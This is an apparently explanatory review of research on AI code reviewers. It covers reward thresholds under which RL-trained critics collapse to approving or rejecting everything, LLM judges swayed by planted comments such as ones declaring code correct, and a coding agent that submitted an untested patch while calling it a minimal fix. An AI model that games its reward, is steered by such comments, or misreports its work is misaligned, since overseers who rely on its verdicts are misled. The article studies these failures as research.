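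Let *q* be the chance that the program is buggy and *p* the chance that the model finds a valid counterexample if it is. Answering "buggy" then earns *r* × *q* × *p* on average, which is more than the safe answer earns if

*r* > 0.3 / (*q* × *p*)

The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, initially wrote valid counterexamples 61% of the time. At that rate, *r* would have to exceed 0.49 if the program is known to be buggy, and 0.98 if half the programs are buggy and the model can't tell which. But before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on 1,059 examples, which raised the rate, *p*, to 73.5%, so the two thresholds for the experiment are about 0.41 and 0.82.

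They trained the model once for each value of *r*, on equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, and tested it on new problems. In the table, the "lead" is the average reward for answering "buggy" on a buggy program minus the 0.3 reward for answering "correct", calculated with the starting value of *p*. The "gap" is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate.

| *r* | Lead of "buggy" on buggy programs | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Gap |
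|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 66% | 20% | 46 points |
| 0.388 | −0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.51 | +0.07 | 39% | 3% | 36 points |
| 0.817 | +0.30 | 74% | 21% | 53 points |
| 1.225 | +0.60 | 93% | 55% | 38 points |
| 0.51, buggy programs only | +0.07 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

With *r* at 0.388, just below the lower threshold, the model learned to approve everything. With *r* at 0.51, its catch rate fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then slowly recovered to 39% by step 100. Throughout that run, looking for a counterexample still brought a higher reward on buggy programs.

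Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the fall to the training method, GRPO. For each program, GRPO here samples eight answers from the model and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. On a correct program, "buggy" always scores 0, so "correct" leads by 0.30. What the model learns from correct programs carries over almost fully to buggy ones. At *r* = 0.51, the 0.30 lead for "correct" on correct programs therefore outweighs the 0.07 lead for "buggy" on buggy ones.

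The stronger pull toward approval fades once the model approves nearly every correct program. All eight answers for a correct program are then the same and earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. Only the buggy programs still produce mixed answers, and the small advantage of answering "buggy" on them slowly raises the catch rate again.

The same reasoning explains the other rows. At 0.817 the two pulls are about equal, and the false rejection rate hardly changed. At 1.225 the pull towards "buggy" is twice as strong as the other, and the model rejected more than half of the correct programs. When the researchers left correct programs out of the training, no pull opposed even the small lead at 0.51, and the model called every program buggy within 30 steps.

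The rewards mostly changed how readily the model labels programs buggy. The gap rose from 46 to 53 points at best, an increase that could be due to chance because it comes from a single run with 337 programs of each kind. A second small model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed the same pattern, with its gap rising from 39 points to 44 at best. The counterexamples improved somewhat. With *r* at 0.817, 80% of the first model's counterexamples were valid after training, up from 73%.

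This improvement is the "race" in the title. If *r* is slightly too low, the model stops looking for counterexamples unless it first gets better at finding them. The researchers tested this on logic puzzles, where the model could safely claim that a statement follows from some given facts and rules, or receive *r* for proving that it doesn't. They compared the normal reward with a "lottery" that gave *r* at random, whether or not the proof was valid, and as often as the normal reward did at the start.

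Just below the threshold, all four models with the normal reward first drifted towards the safe answer and then recovered, recognising 68 to 85% of the statements that don't follow, while the four models with the lottery ended at 1% or less. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore recommend rewarding valid proofs generously until the model has improved, and only then lowering *r*. This approach worked on the logic puzzles, but they did not try it on code.

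### Seeing bugs in correct code

The model trained only on buggy programs learned to reject everything. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found in *PreciseCoder* that models that repair programs can develop a similar tendency. They trained three Qwen models on 5,274 programs, each with one faulty line, and rewarded repairs that passed the program's tests. They then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, where the right response was to change nothing.

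| Model size (parameters) | Left unchanged before training | After rewarding passed tests only | After adding a score for the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 9 billion | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27 billion | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

A reward for passed tests depends only on the finished program, so needless changes don't lower it as long as the tests still pass. Every program used in training also had a bug, so assuming there was one never lowered a model's reward.

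Zhan and colleagues' remedy is to score the edits as well. They take the known repair, replace the part that fixes one fault with the model's own edit, and run the tests to see whether the edit works there. *Recall* is the share of faults that the model fixed, and *precision* is roughly the share of its changed lines that were necessary. Two-thirds of the reward comes from passing the tests and one-third from F1, which combines precision and recall:

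F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model fixes a one-line fault by changing four lines, its precision is 25%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 0.4. The reward is 2/3 + 0.4/3 = 0.8, whereas a one-line repair earns 1. In training, the researchers rescale the two parts separately before adding them. Trained with this reward, the smallest model changed an average of 3.0 lines per buggy program, down from 13.8 with the tests-only reward, and repaired about as many programs. It also left far more correct programs unchanged, although its training data still included no correct programs.

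A model may change a correct program without having detected a bug in it, especially when asked to fix it. Many of the changes were harmless. After tests-only training, the smallest model edited about 81% of the correct programs but broke only 17.8%, slightly fewer than before training. The evidence of harm is stronger in larger projects. The researchers gave the largest model projects that already contained the developers' fix and asked it to solve the problem. It broke 11.0% of the projects before training, 13.1% after tests-only training and 8.9% after training with the edit score.

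The models' written reasoning suggests that the edit score encouraged checking. On correct programs, the 9-billion-parameter model trained with the edit score proposed 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words of reasoning, compared with 10.8 after tests-only training. It left 68% of programs unchanged in the quarter of cases where it proposed the most bugs, and 21% in the quarter where it proposed the fewest. It apparently learned to consider possible bugs and dismiss them.

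### Does the critic find the fault or guess the verdict?

A critic rewarded only for its verdict can often score well by guessing the more common one. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, the judge in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tended to guess this way without testing the program when only its verdict was rewarded. Its developers therefore gave little reward for a rejection unless the judge also gave a working counterexample.

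Hu and Chong's critic approved 85% of successful attempts and 36% of failed ones, so it was not simply guessing. But it may not have found the faults in the code. The record of an attempt can include failed tests that the agent ran itself, and the critic could have relied on those. The researchers also split the data by task rather than by project, so the critic could have learned which projects' tasks usually fail. They have not yet checked whether its analyses are correct, and the reward does not depend on the analyses.

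Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, partially check the critic's reasons by also training it to name the type of failure, such as a timeout, a missing import or a wrong result. A label like "wrong result" still gives little indication of which line is at fault. They use the critic's scores to help train a program-writing model, but give them weight only to the extent that they agree with the test results on that model's attempts at the same problem. The program-writing model averaged 48.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.9% without a critic.

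A working counterexample is better evidence, but some are easy to find by luck. Any input where *d* is not zero exposes the faulty sequence program, so a model could earn *r* on that program without reading the code. A comparison with random inputs would show how much of the 80% validity comes from understanding the fault.

Tao and colleagues' reward is the hardest to earn by guessing, because the critic must also supply the right answer and, to get the full reward, separate correct patches from incorrect ones. However, their critic writes its test before any patch exists. It learns to work out what the program should do, which is only part of reviewing someone else's code. The test-and-repair framework is closer to code review, because its critic reads the program it is trying to break.

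A critic that approves a faulty program may still have information about the fault. Bottman and Oblomkov studied ten models that, after reinforcement learning, gave the safe answer, "follows", almost every time on the easier logic puzzles. The researchers had fitted a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, before that training. Given one statement that follows and one that doesn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99% of the time after the training.

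## Language models as judges of code correctness

The simplest AI reviewer is a general language model with no training as a critic. It receives a task description and a program, and judges whether the program is correct without running any code. The wording of the request, a comment in the code or a remark about the program's author can change how many programs a model approves, and approvals of correct and incorrect programs tend to rise and fall together.

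### Longer prompts and false rejections

In March 2026, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reported a test of five models on HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known faults. For each of more than 700 tasks, the models judged a correct program and a buggy one separately. The shortest of three prompts asked only for "yes" or "no". The second also asked for a brief explanation. The third asked the model to explain the fault and supply a corrected program if it answered "no".

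The table shows the results on HumanEval, with the false approval rate first and the false rejection rate second.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0.0% / 58.5% | 0.0% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |
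| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |

GPT-4o changed the most between the shortest and longest prompts. With the longest, it made 4 fewer false approvals but rejected 77 more of the 164 correct programs. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451, while its false approvals fell from 19 to almost none.

Both longer prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation. If the models kept to that order, the explanations cannot have informed the verdicts, so the request alone changed them. An instruction to describe and repair a fault may suggest that there is one. But asking for an explanation hardly changed Gemini's verdicts, and it made Mistral more lenient.

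Mistral's results also show how overall accuracy can hide a change in the types of error a model makes. When the prompt asked for an explanation, Mistral approved more than twice as many buggy programs (24, up from 11) and rejected fewer correct ones (51, down from 59). Its accuracy over all 328 programs fell only slightly, from 78.7% to 77.1%.

Accuracy also depends on the share of programs that are correct. GPT-4o's accuracy on MBPP, where half of the programs were correct, fell from 80% with the shortest prompt to 56% with the longest. If only one program in 15 had been correct and each prompt's error rates had stayed the same, the two prompts would have given about the same accuracy.

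The researchers sorted the models' 4,190 explanations for false rejections by the main complaint. In 48%, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would prove it. The model cited a requirement that wasn't in the task in another 14%, alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" instead of "at most") in 13%, and misread the task in 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

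Even when a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation matched the labelled type of bug only 38 to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. GPT-4o judged the matches, and the labels are coarse. In one example, a program that counts a number's digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The reviewing model identified that condition and described its effect, but GPT-4o marked the explanation wrong because it described the bug as missing logic, while the label was a misused value. The match rates therefore probably understate how often the models found the fault.

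Another experiment used the models' proposed fixes to correct false rejections. It ran the original program and the model's revision, and changed the verdict to approval if both passed the tests and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. The average false rejection rate on MBPP fell from 69.0% to 28.9%. However, this method uses the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer in this setting doesn't have.

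### Code by models and code by people

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested eight older models on CoderEval, a set of 460 Java and Python tasks. They first dropped 59 tasks whose reference solution failed the tests and 27 whose tests passed even with an empty function or one that only returned a fixed value. Each model wrote functions for the remaining 374 tasks, then judged all the models' functions and the human-written reference solutions.

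GPT-4-turbo was the best reviewer, but its approval was weak evidence that a function was correct. It approved 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it approved 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. The smallest models did little better than chance.

Crupi and colleagues also tested whether reviewers favoured code from particular sources. For each source, they subtracted the share of functions that passed the tests from the share that a reviewer approved, so a positive score means the reviewer overrated the code. The average score for the five best reviewers in Java was between +0.24 and +0.33 for each model's code and −0.45 for human-written code. The researchers suggest that human code may look less natural to a language model.

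This comparison exaggerates the difference. All the human-written functions pass the tests, so a reviewer can only underrate them, whereas many model-written functions fail and can be overrated. A reviewer could easily produce the same pattern while ignoring authorship.

Even among correct functions, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java ones, while the published rates imply that it rejected only about 20% of the model-written ones. Task difficulty could also explain part of this difference, because the models' correct functions come from tasks that models can solve, while the human-written functions cover every task, including the hardest. The evidence that models favour their own code in particular is even weaker, since only GPT-4-turbo showed such a preference and the effect was negligible.

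To find out why the models erred, the researchers read 15 false approvals and 15 false rejections from each model. In 37% of the false approvals, the model overlooked incorrect behaviour, such as a missing check that the task explicitly required. In 32%, it lacked context, for example because the function had to use an object defined elsewhere in the project. In another 27%, the task description was ambiguous.

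Of the false rejections, 33% rested on hallucinations, such as criticism of statements that weren't in the function, and 19% rested on misread code. A few were actually correct, because the function was wrong and the tests had missed it. Missing context can't be the main problem, since the results were similar for functions that needed only the language's standard library.

A further experiment tested whether the models understood the code they correctly approved. The researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had approved. For each, they made one mutant and one rewrite with the same behaviour, for instance with a different kind of loop or a renamed variable. Both models rejected at least 88% of the mutants, but GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. The models may therefore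 have rejected some of the mutants only because they looked different.

### Comments, names and unused code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effect of such superficial differences. From AtCoder's beginner contests, they took 200 correct and 200 incorrect human-written programs in each of five programming languages. They removed all comments, then made six kinds of change that don't affect a program's behaviour. For two of their six models, the table gives the share of Python programs each approved.

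| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment claiming an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Comment claiming a novice author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
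| Variables renamed to random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| One unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

Misleading descriptions had the largest effect on GPT-4o, whose approval of correct Java programs fell by 26.7 percentage points. A comment declaring the code correct raised Llama 3.1 70B's false approval rate in Python from 16.5% to 41.9%. This is a more serious failure than GPT-4o's, because a careful person might also hesitate over a program whose comments describe a different task. Claims of expertise had little effect, and with only 200 programs per group, shifts of two or three points could be chance.

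GPT-4o's false approval rate in the table ranges from 17.5% to 49.0%, but the gap between its approval rates for correct and wrong programs stays between 43 and 51 percentage points. The comments and names mostly changed how often it approved programs, whether correct or wrong. Claude's gap varied more, from 34 to 48 points, and misleading descriptions reduced it the most.

Random variable names made the models more lenient, even though they would make a program harder for most people to follow. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, this effect appeared with names of two random letters and grew as the names got longer. Unused functions had a similar effect when there were many of them. With eight in a Python program, Gemini approved 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the wrong ones, up from 37%.

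Moon and colleagues then asked Gemini to write test cases before judging each program. The average shift caused by the changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs, and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. But accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

One possible reason is that writing tests is harder for models than judging programs. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models judged programs with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90. The test suites they wrote caught 94 to 99.8% of wrong programs but accepted only 19 to 42% of correct ones. Suites that accepted the reference solution rejected at most 5% of other correct programs, so most false rejections came from suites that also rejected the reference solution.

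### Authors, warnings and earlier verdicts

Information outside the program can have the same kind of effect. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code contained security vulnerabilities. The main dataset has 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples and 435 harmless counterparts. The code stayed the same, and the researchers changed only a sentence in the request, which came in a reassuring and an alarming version:

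- The author is a principal security engineer who used to work at Google's Project Zero, or a newly hired junior developer.
- Recognising safe code prevents needless delays, or missing vulnerable code can lead to a serious breach.
- An automated analysis has marked the code safe, or has marked it vulnerable.

The next table shows how many percentage points the catch rate and the false rejection rate rose when the alarming version replaced the reassuring one. A false rejection here means calling harmless code vulnerable.

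| Model | Author | Consequences | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |

The two numbers in each cell are close, so the models caught more vulnerabilities only by flagging more code, both vulnerable and harmless. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that these cues change how readily a model flags code but not how well it distinguishes vulnerable code from harmless code. They also found that models often changed their answer from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the vulnerability.

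However, these models had little ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code in the first place. When the researchers varied the author, only 49 to 55% of the code that the models flagged was vulnerable. Flagging code at random would have given 50%, because half of the samples were vulnerable. The experiment therefore can't show whether a cue would harm a more capable reviewer. Moon and colleagues' results are better evidence of this, because GPT-4o could tell many correct programs from wrong ones and largely kept this ability.

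The reassuring sentence about delays lowered the catch rate by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral request, while the warning about a breach left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that the models may already treat a missed vulnerability as serious, so a reminder adds little.

The code author's reputation had little overall effect on the three commercial models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the request named the expert and 15 others only when it named the junior developer. The researchers interpret this as two opposite effects that cancel out, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce some of these differences.

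### What newer models have changed

Unlike newer models, many of the models in these experiments answer without first writing out long reasoning. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models on a task that is slightly easier to score, choosing the correct one of two programs, where guessing gives 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 58% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 53%. Two reasoning models from the same companies, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79% and 82%.

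Even with reasoning, the models' verdicts depended on how the programs were presented. For some models, accuracy changed by up to 14% depending on whether the correct program came first or second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to order, but changing the stated consequences shifted its catch rate by 20 points in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment.

More recent models judge single programs much better. *Beyond the Verdict* includes a test on 900 programs, a third of them correct, for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the problem and the program, correctly judged 94.8% of the programs for the easier problems and 82.4% of those for the harder ones. Qwen3.6, a much smaller open model, scored 66.4% and 64.6%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every program.

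The same work gives false approval rates for a second collection, which contains only faulty programs. Claude Opus 4.8 approved 15% of the programs that the contest site's standard tests had caught, and 24% of those that had passed these tests but later failed on an input that another user found. Qwen3.6 approved only 12% of this harder group, but it was evidently rejecting many programs without knowing what was wrong with them. When the models had to supply an input that exposed the fault, Claude succeeded for 67% of the harder group and Qwen3.6 for 11%.

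The choice of test can also change which reviewer looks better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that a contest would accept a program. The problems were unpublished before the contest, so the models could not have seen them in training. A model's score is the probability that it ranks a random accepted program above a random rejected one, and guessing would score 0.5. A Gemini model scored 0.77 and a Claude model 0.70, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers inserted single faults into accepted programs, the Claude model was better at detecting them, scoring 0.84 to the Gemini model's 0.75.

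The models also did far better when given the full problem statement instead of only the problem's identifier, gaining 0.13 to 0.30 on the main score. Some of a reviewer's apparent weakness may therefore come from having too little information about the problem.

Language models don't always over-reject as GPT-4o did. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged formal specifications it had written for contest problems. It wrongly accepted 49 of 191 faulty specifications (26%) and wrongly rejected 26 of 336 good ones (8%). The model was checking its own work, and specifications differ from programs, so the result doesn't show which error newer models make more often when they review code.

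None of these tests of newer models repeats the experiments on longer prompts, comments or variable names. Higher accuracy leaves less room for such effects, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 still changed many security verdicts when a single sentence in the request changed.

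## Coding-agent patches that leave out required behaviour

A patch from a coding agent shows only the lines the agent changed, so a reviewer can easily overlook a case the agent never handled. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether small or older models can catch such omissions in the work of newer agents. Most of these reviewers judged nearly every patch correctly when they could read the hidden test results. But a system that could use only evidence available to a real user rejected about two-thirds of the correct patches.

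### The patches and their labels

In the main set of 154 runs, an agent built on GPT-5.4 tried to solve tasks from two subsets of SWE-bench. Each run produced a patch, a record of the agent's steps and usually a summary. Guo and colleagues removed any tests the agent had added, then ran the official tests. A patch counts as correct only if it passes both the tests for the requested change and the tests for behaviour that already worked. A second set contains 59 runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

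| Result | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53 | 15 |
| Omission | 76 | 33 |
| Broke something that had worked | 9 | 1 |
| No code changed | 16 | 10 |

An omission here is a missing branch, implementation or check. The category seems very broad, because every defective patch that changed some code is either an omission or a regression. A patch that handles the right case incorrectly presumably counts as an omission too.

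Studies with finer categories differ on how common omissions are. *SWE-Bench 5G* (2026), which covers software for mobile networks, reports incomplete fixes as the main type of failure, with 72 to 80 cases per model. In *BC-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, incomplete fixes account for 36 of the 176 failed attempts by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. *EviACT* (2026) reports that 13.5% of 200 failed runs were partial repairs, while in 45% the agent edited the wrong place.

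### A check that lets the number 1 through

In Django, a Python framework for building websites, a programmer can write `isnull=True` in a database query to find the records in which a field is empty, or `isnull=False` to find the others. In *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, Ericson proposed that Django raise an error for any other value, and this proposal became a SWE-bench task.

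The GPT-5.4 agent added a check that raises an error if the value is `not in (True, False)`. The check still accepts the integers 1 and 0, because `in` tests whether values are equal and Python treats 1 as equal to True and 0 as equal to False.

| Value | Required result | Result with the agent's patch |
|---|---|---|
| True | accept | accept |
| "false" (a piece of text) | error | error |
| 1 | error | **accept** |
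| 0 | error | **accept** |

A check of the value's type, which a Django maintainer suggested in the discussion of the proposal, would have stopped both integers.

The agent also wrote a test that passes in the value 1 and expects an error. The test would have failed on the agent's patch, but the agent never managed to run the test. Its tools blocked one command because it contained a full file path, and the next command ran no tests because none were found. The agent then ended the run and described its work as a minimal fix. A reviewer who reads the patch sees a plausible check in the right file and a test for the requested behaviour.

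Other omissions come from mistakes about what the existing code does. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 400 runs by four open models on SWE-bench Pro and traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false statements in the models' written reasoning. In one run, the model wrote that the code already handled every numbered email field, but it handled only the first two, so the patch was wrong. When the researchers corrected such a statement just before the agent submitted its patch, the agent fixed the related defect 89% of the time. A false statement alone is a poor sign that a patch is wrong, because 96.7% of the successful runs also contained at least one.

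### Evidence that nobody has checked

Guo and colleagues tested the same six reviewers with different evidence. The reviewers ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to GPT-4.1. Each voted five times on every patch, and the majority decided between "accept", "reject" and "uncertain". The researchers used 32 of the GPT-5.4 runs, all on Django, to design their methods, and kept the other 122 for the final measurements.

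Given only the task and the patch, Llama missed all nine omissions in the design set. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects. Reviewers in this condition rejected hardly any correct patches, but only because they accepted almost everything. Giving reviewers the full record of the agent's steps didn't solve the problem either. With that record, one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caught only 17% of omissions.

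The researchers then automatically organised the material into a report that matched the changed code to the task's requirements and listed the commands the agent had used to check its work, along with unverified warnings about possible gaps. For the Django patch, the report included a note that the check "can be surprising for 0/1", and Llama's verdict changed from five votes for acceptance to five for rejection. Rejecting the patch was right, but with the same kind of report Llama also rejected 75.5% of the correct patches in the main set.

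GPT-4.1 reacted in the same way. In the design set, it caught 10 of 11 defective patches (91%) and rejected 18 of 21 correct ones (86%). On the other 122 runs, it caught 69% of the defective patches and rejected 62% of the correct ones. No reviewer's catch rate on those runs exceeded its false rejection rate by more than 10 percentage points, and two reviewers rejected correct patches slightly more often than defective ones. The reports made reviewers more likely to reject patches, but hardly helped them tell correct patches from defective ones.

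Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, caught only 28% of the defects, while Llama caught 70%, though Qwen3 also rejected far fewer correct patches. Asking a model for eleven votes instead of five changed the share of correct decisions by only one to three percentage points on average, as expected if its errors are mostly systematic.

A further 198 runs, by GPT-5.4 on tasks in nine other programming languages and by Claude Sonnet 5 on Python tasks, produced 61 correct patches and 137 empty submissions, in which the agent had changed nothing. Three of the reviewers read the organised reports for these runs and accepted 12, 5 and 7 of the 61 correct patches. Llama rejected 37 of the correct patches, and GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for 40. Without the reports, Llama accepted 64 of the 137 empty submissions.

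### Naming the missing piece

Unchecked warnings might fail because they are often wrong or because reviewers can't use them. To tell these explanations apart, Guo and colleagues took correct patches by the projects' developers and deleted one necessary piece from each. In the 15 hardest cases, the missing piece was a branch of the logic, and the code still ran without it. Reviewers judged these patches with the organised report, then again after the researchers added a line naming the missing piece.

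| Reviewer | Catch rate with the report | With the missing piece named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 100% |

A control that replaced this line with an empty section confirmed that the gain came from the information, not the format. The reviewers can therefore act on a true hint. But all 15 patches were defective and every hint was true, so a reviewer that believed every hint would also score 100%. The many false rejections on real patches suggest that these reviewers often believe false hints too.

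A working system would also have to find the omission without being told what it is. When the researchers asked a language model to suggest what a patch lacked, its unverified suggestions caused the same false alarms. The agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 planted omissions, but a reviewer can rely on such reports only if the agent is honest.

### Giving reviewers the official test results

Guo and colleagues call a disputed requirement *groundable* if an independent check, such as running a test, can settle whether the patch meets it. To see how well the reviewers could do with a reliable check, Guo and colleagues added the official test results to the evidence. They tried this with and without the unchecked warnings and used the design set to choose the better version for each reviewer. The table gives the catch rate and then the false rejection rate on the other 122 runs.

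| Reviewer | Unchecked report | Official test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 75% | 98% / 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% / 66% | 96% / 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% / 44% | 91% / 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% / 41% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% / 19% | 90% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 62% | 100% / 0% |

Five of the six reviewers improved on both rates, and two judged all 122 patches correctly. Three reviewers also judged the Gemini patches. They caught all 44 defective ones, and the only mistake was that Llama rejected one of the 15 correct patches.

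These scores are an upper bound because the official tests also supply the labels. A reviewer who reads that the required tests failed already has the answer, so the experiment measures whether the model can read a test result and act on it. A user who has just received a patch normally doesn't have these tests, which in SWE-bench come from developers who had already fixed the problem. Anyone who did have them could reject failing patches automatically, without a reviewer.

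Some models still got the answer wrong. In one case, all five of Llama's votes were to reject a correct patch to a PHP project, although the evidence showed that the patch had passed both sets of official tests. In four votes, Llama wrote that tests had failed but quoted the line reporting that they had passed. In the fifth, it changed "passed" to "failed" in the quotation. The task description explained at length how the code had failed before the patch, and Llama apparently confused this description with the test results. Qwen 2.5 72B made the same mistake much more often. In 173 of the 198 false rejections that the researchers examined, its answer contradicted the evidence it cited. Explicit instructions to rely on the official results did not fix this. The researchers recommend that a program, rather than a small model, act on any decisive test result.

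### A generated test in place of the official ones

For a system that people could actually use, the researchers needed a check that doesn't rely on the official tests. Their *cascade* has four steps and stops as soon as one of them gives a verdict:

1. Reject the submission if the agent changed no code.
2. Look for errors that are visible without running the code, such as a name that nothing defines. Reject the patch if it caused the error.
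3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the task description and the patch, with up to three attempts. Run it on the unpatched code, and discard it unless it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code, accept the patch if the test passes and reject it if the test fails.
4. If there is still no verdict, let Llama 3.1 8B judge the patch from the available evidence. It may answer "uncertain".

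One task was to give uploaded files the same default access permissions, 644. The generated test saved two files and checked the permissions of both. On the unpatched code, one file had permissions of 600, so the test failed and the cascade kept the test. The test then passed on the agent's patch, which the cascade correctly accepted.

Running the tests on unpatched code removes those that would pass whether or not the agent had fixed anything. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, show that agents often rely on such tests. They recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing bugs, and repeated each check on the original code and on the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about the bug. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch without any passing check that gave information about the bug.

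But a test can fail on the unpatched code and still miss an omission. Suppose a generated test for the Django task checks only that the string "false" raises an error. It fails on the original code, which accepts any value, and passes on the agent's patch, so the cascade would accept the patch even though it still allows the value 1.

### How well the cascade worked

The researchers finalized the design and then ran the cascade once on each set of patches. *Coverage* is the share of patches that received a verdict, and *risk* is the share of those verdicts that were wrong. They left out one of the 122 GPT-5.4 runs because a file was missing.

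| | GPT-5.4 (121 patches) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (59 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 89% | 86% |
| Risk | 33% | 26% |
| Catch rate | 76% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 66% | 67% |

The published rates imply the following counts for GPT-5.4:

| | Rejected | Accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 defective patches | 68 | 15 | 6 |
| 32 correct patches | 21 | 4 | 7 |

Only 4 of the 19 accepted patches (21%) were correct, compared with 26% of the whole set, so a user would have gained nothing by trusting an acceptance. Rejecting all 121 patches would have produced a lower risk than the cascade, 26%, and rejecting all the Gemini patches would have produced 25%. The other usable methods tested had lower risk than the cascade only because they left more patches undecided, between 25% and 66%.

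The first three steps decided only 36 of the 121 patches, and 14 or 15 of those were empty submissions that needed no test. The other 85 went to Llama, the last step, which caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. By the counts above, 27 of those 85 were correct, and Llama accepted one of them.

The generated tests gave useful evidence only when a patch failed them. When a test that had failed on the unpatched code also failed on the patch, rejecting the patch was right in 9 of 11 cases (82%). When the test passed, accepting the patch was right in only 3 of 10 cases (30%). Both percentages are very uncertain because the samples are so small. About 30% of all non-empty patches were correct, so a pass added no apparent information. Guo and colleagues had to keep the acceptance rule because they had already fixed the design, but they do not recommend accepting patches on this basis.

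Some generated tests checked too little. In one Django task, the administration pages displayed stored data in an invalid format. The generated test covered only one of the faults that the official tests check, so it passed on a patch that left out other required behaviour. Other tests checked too much and failed even on the developers' own fix.

The researchers tried several remedies on the design set. Rerunning failed tests in a more faithful copy of each project's software environment produced no further verdicts. Letting the model repair its tests increased the number of patches that tests could decide from 13 to 16 out of 32. The researchers also worried that a model that sees the patch might write a test to suit it, but they found no test that passed on the agent's patch and failed on the developers' fix, and hiding the patch led to worse tests. For the Gemini patches, the same model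 wrote both the patches and the tests, so it could overlook the same things in both, although the cascade's results there were no worse.

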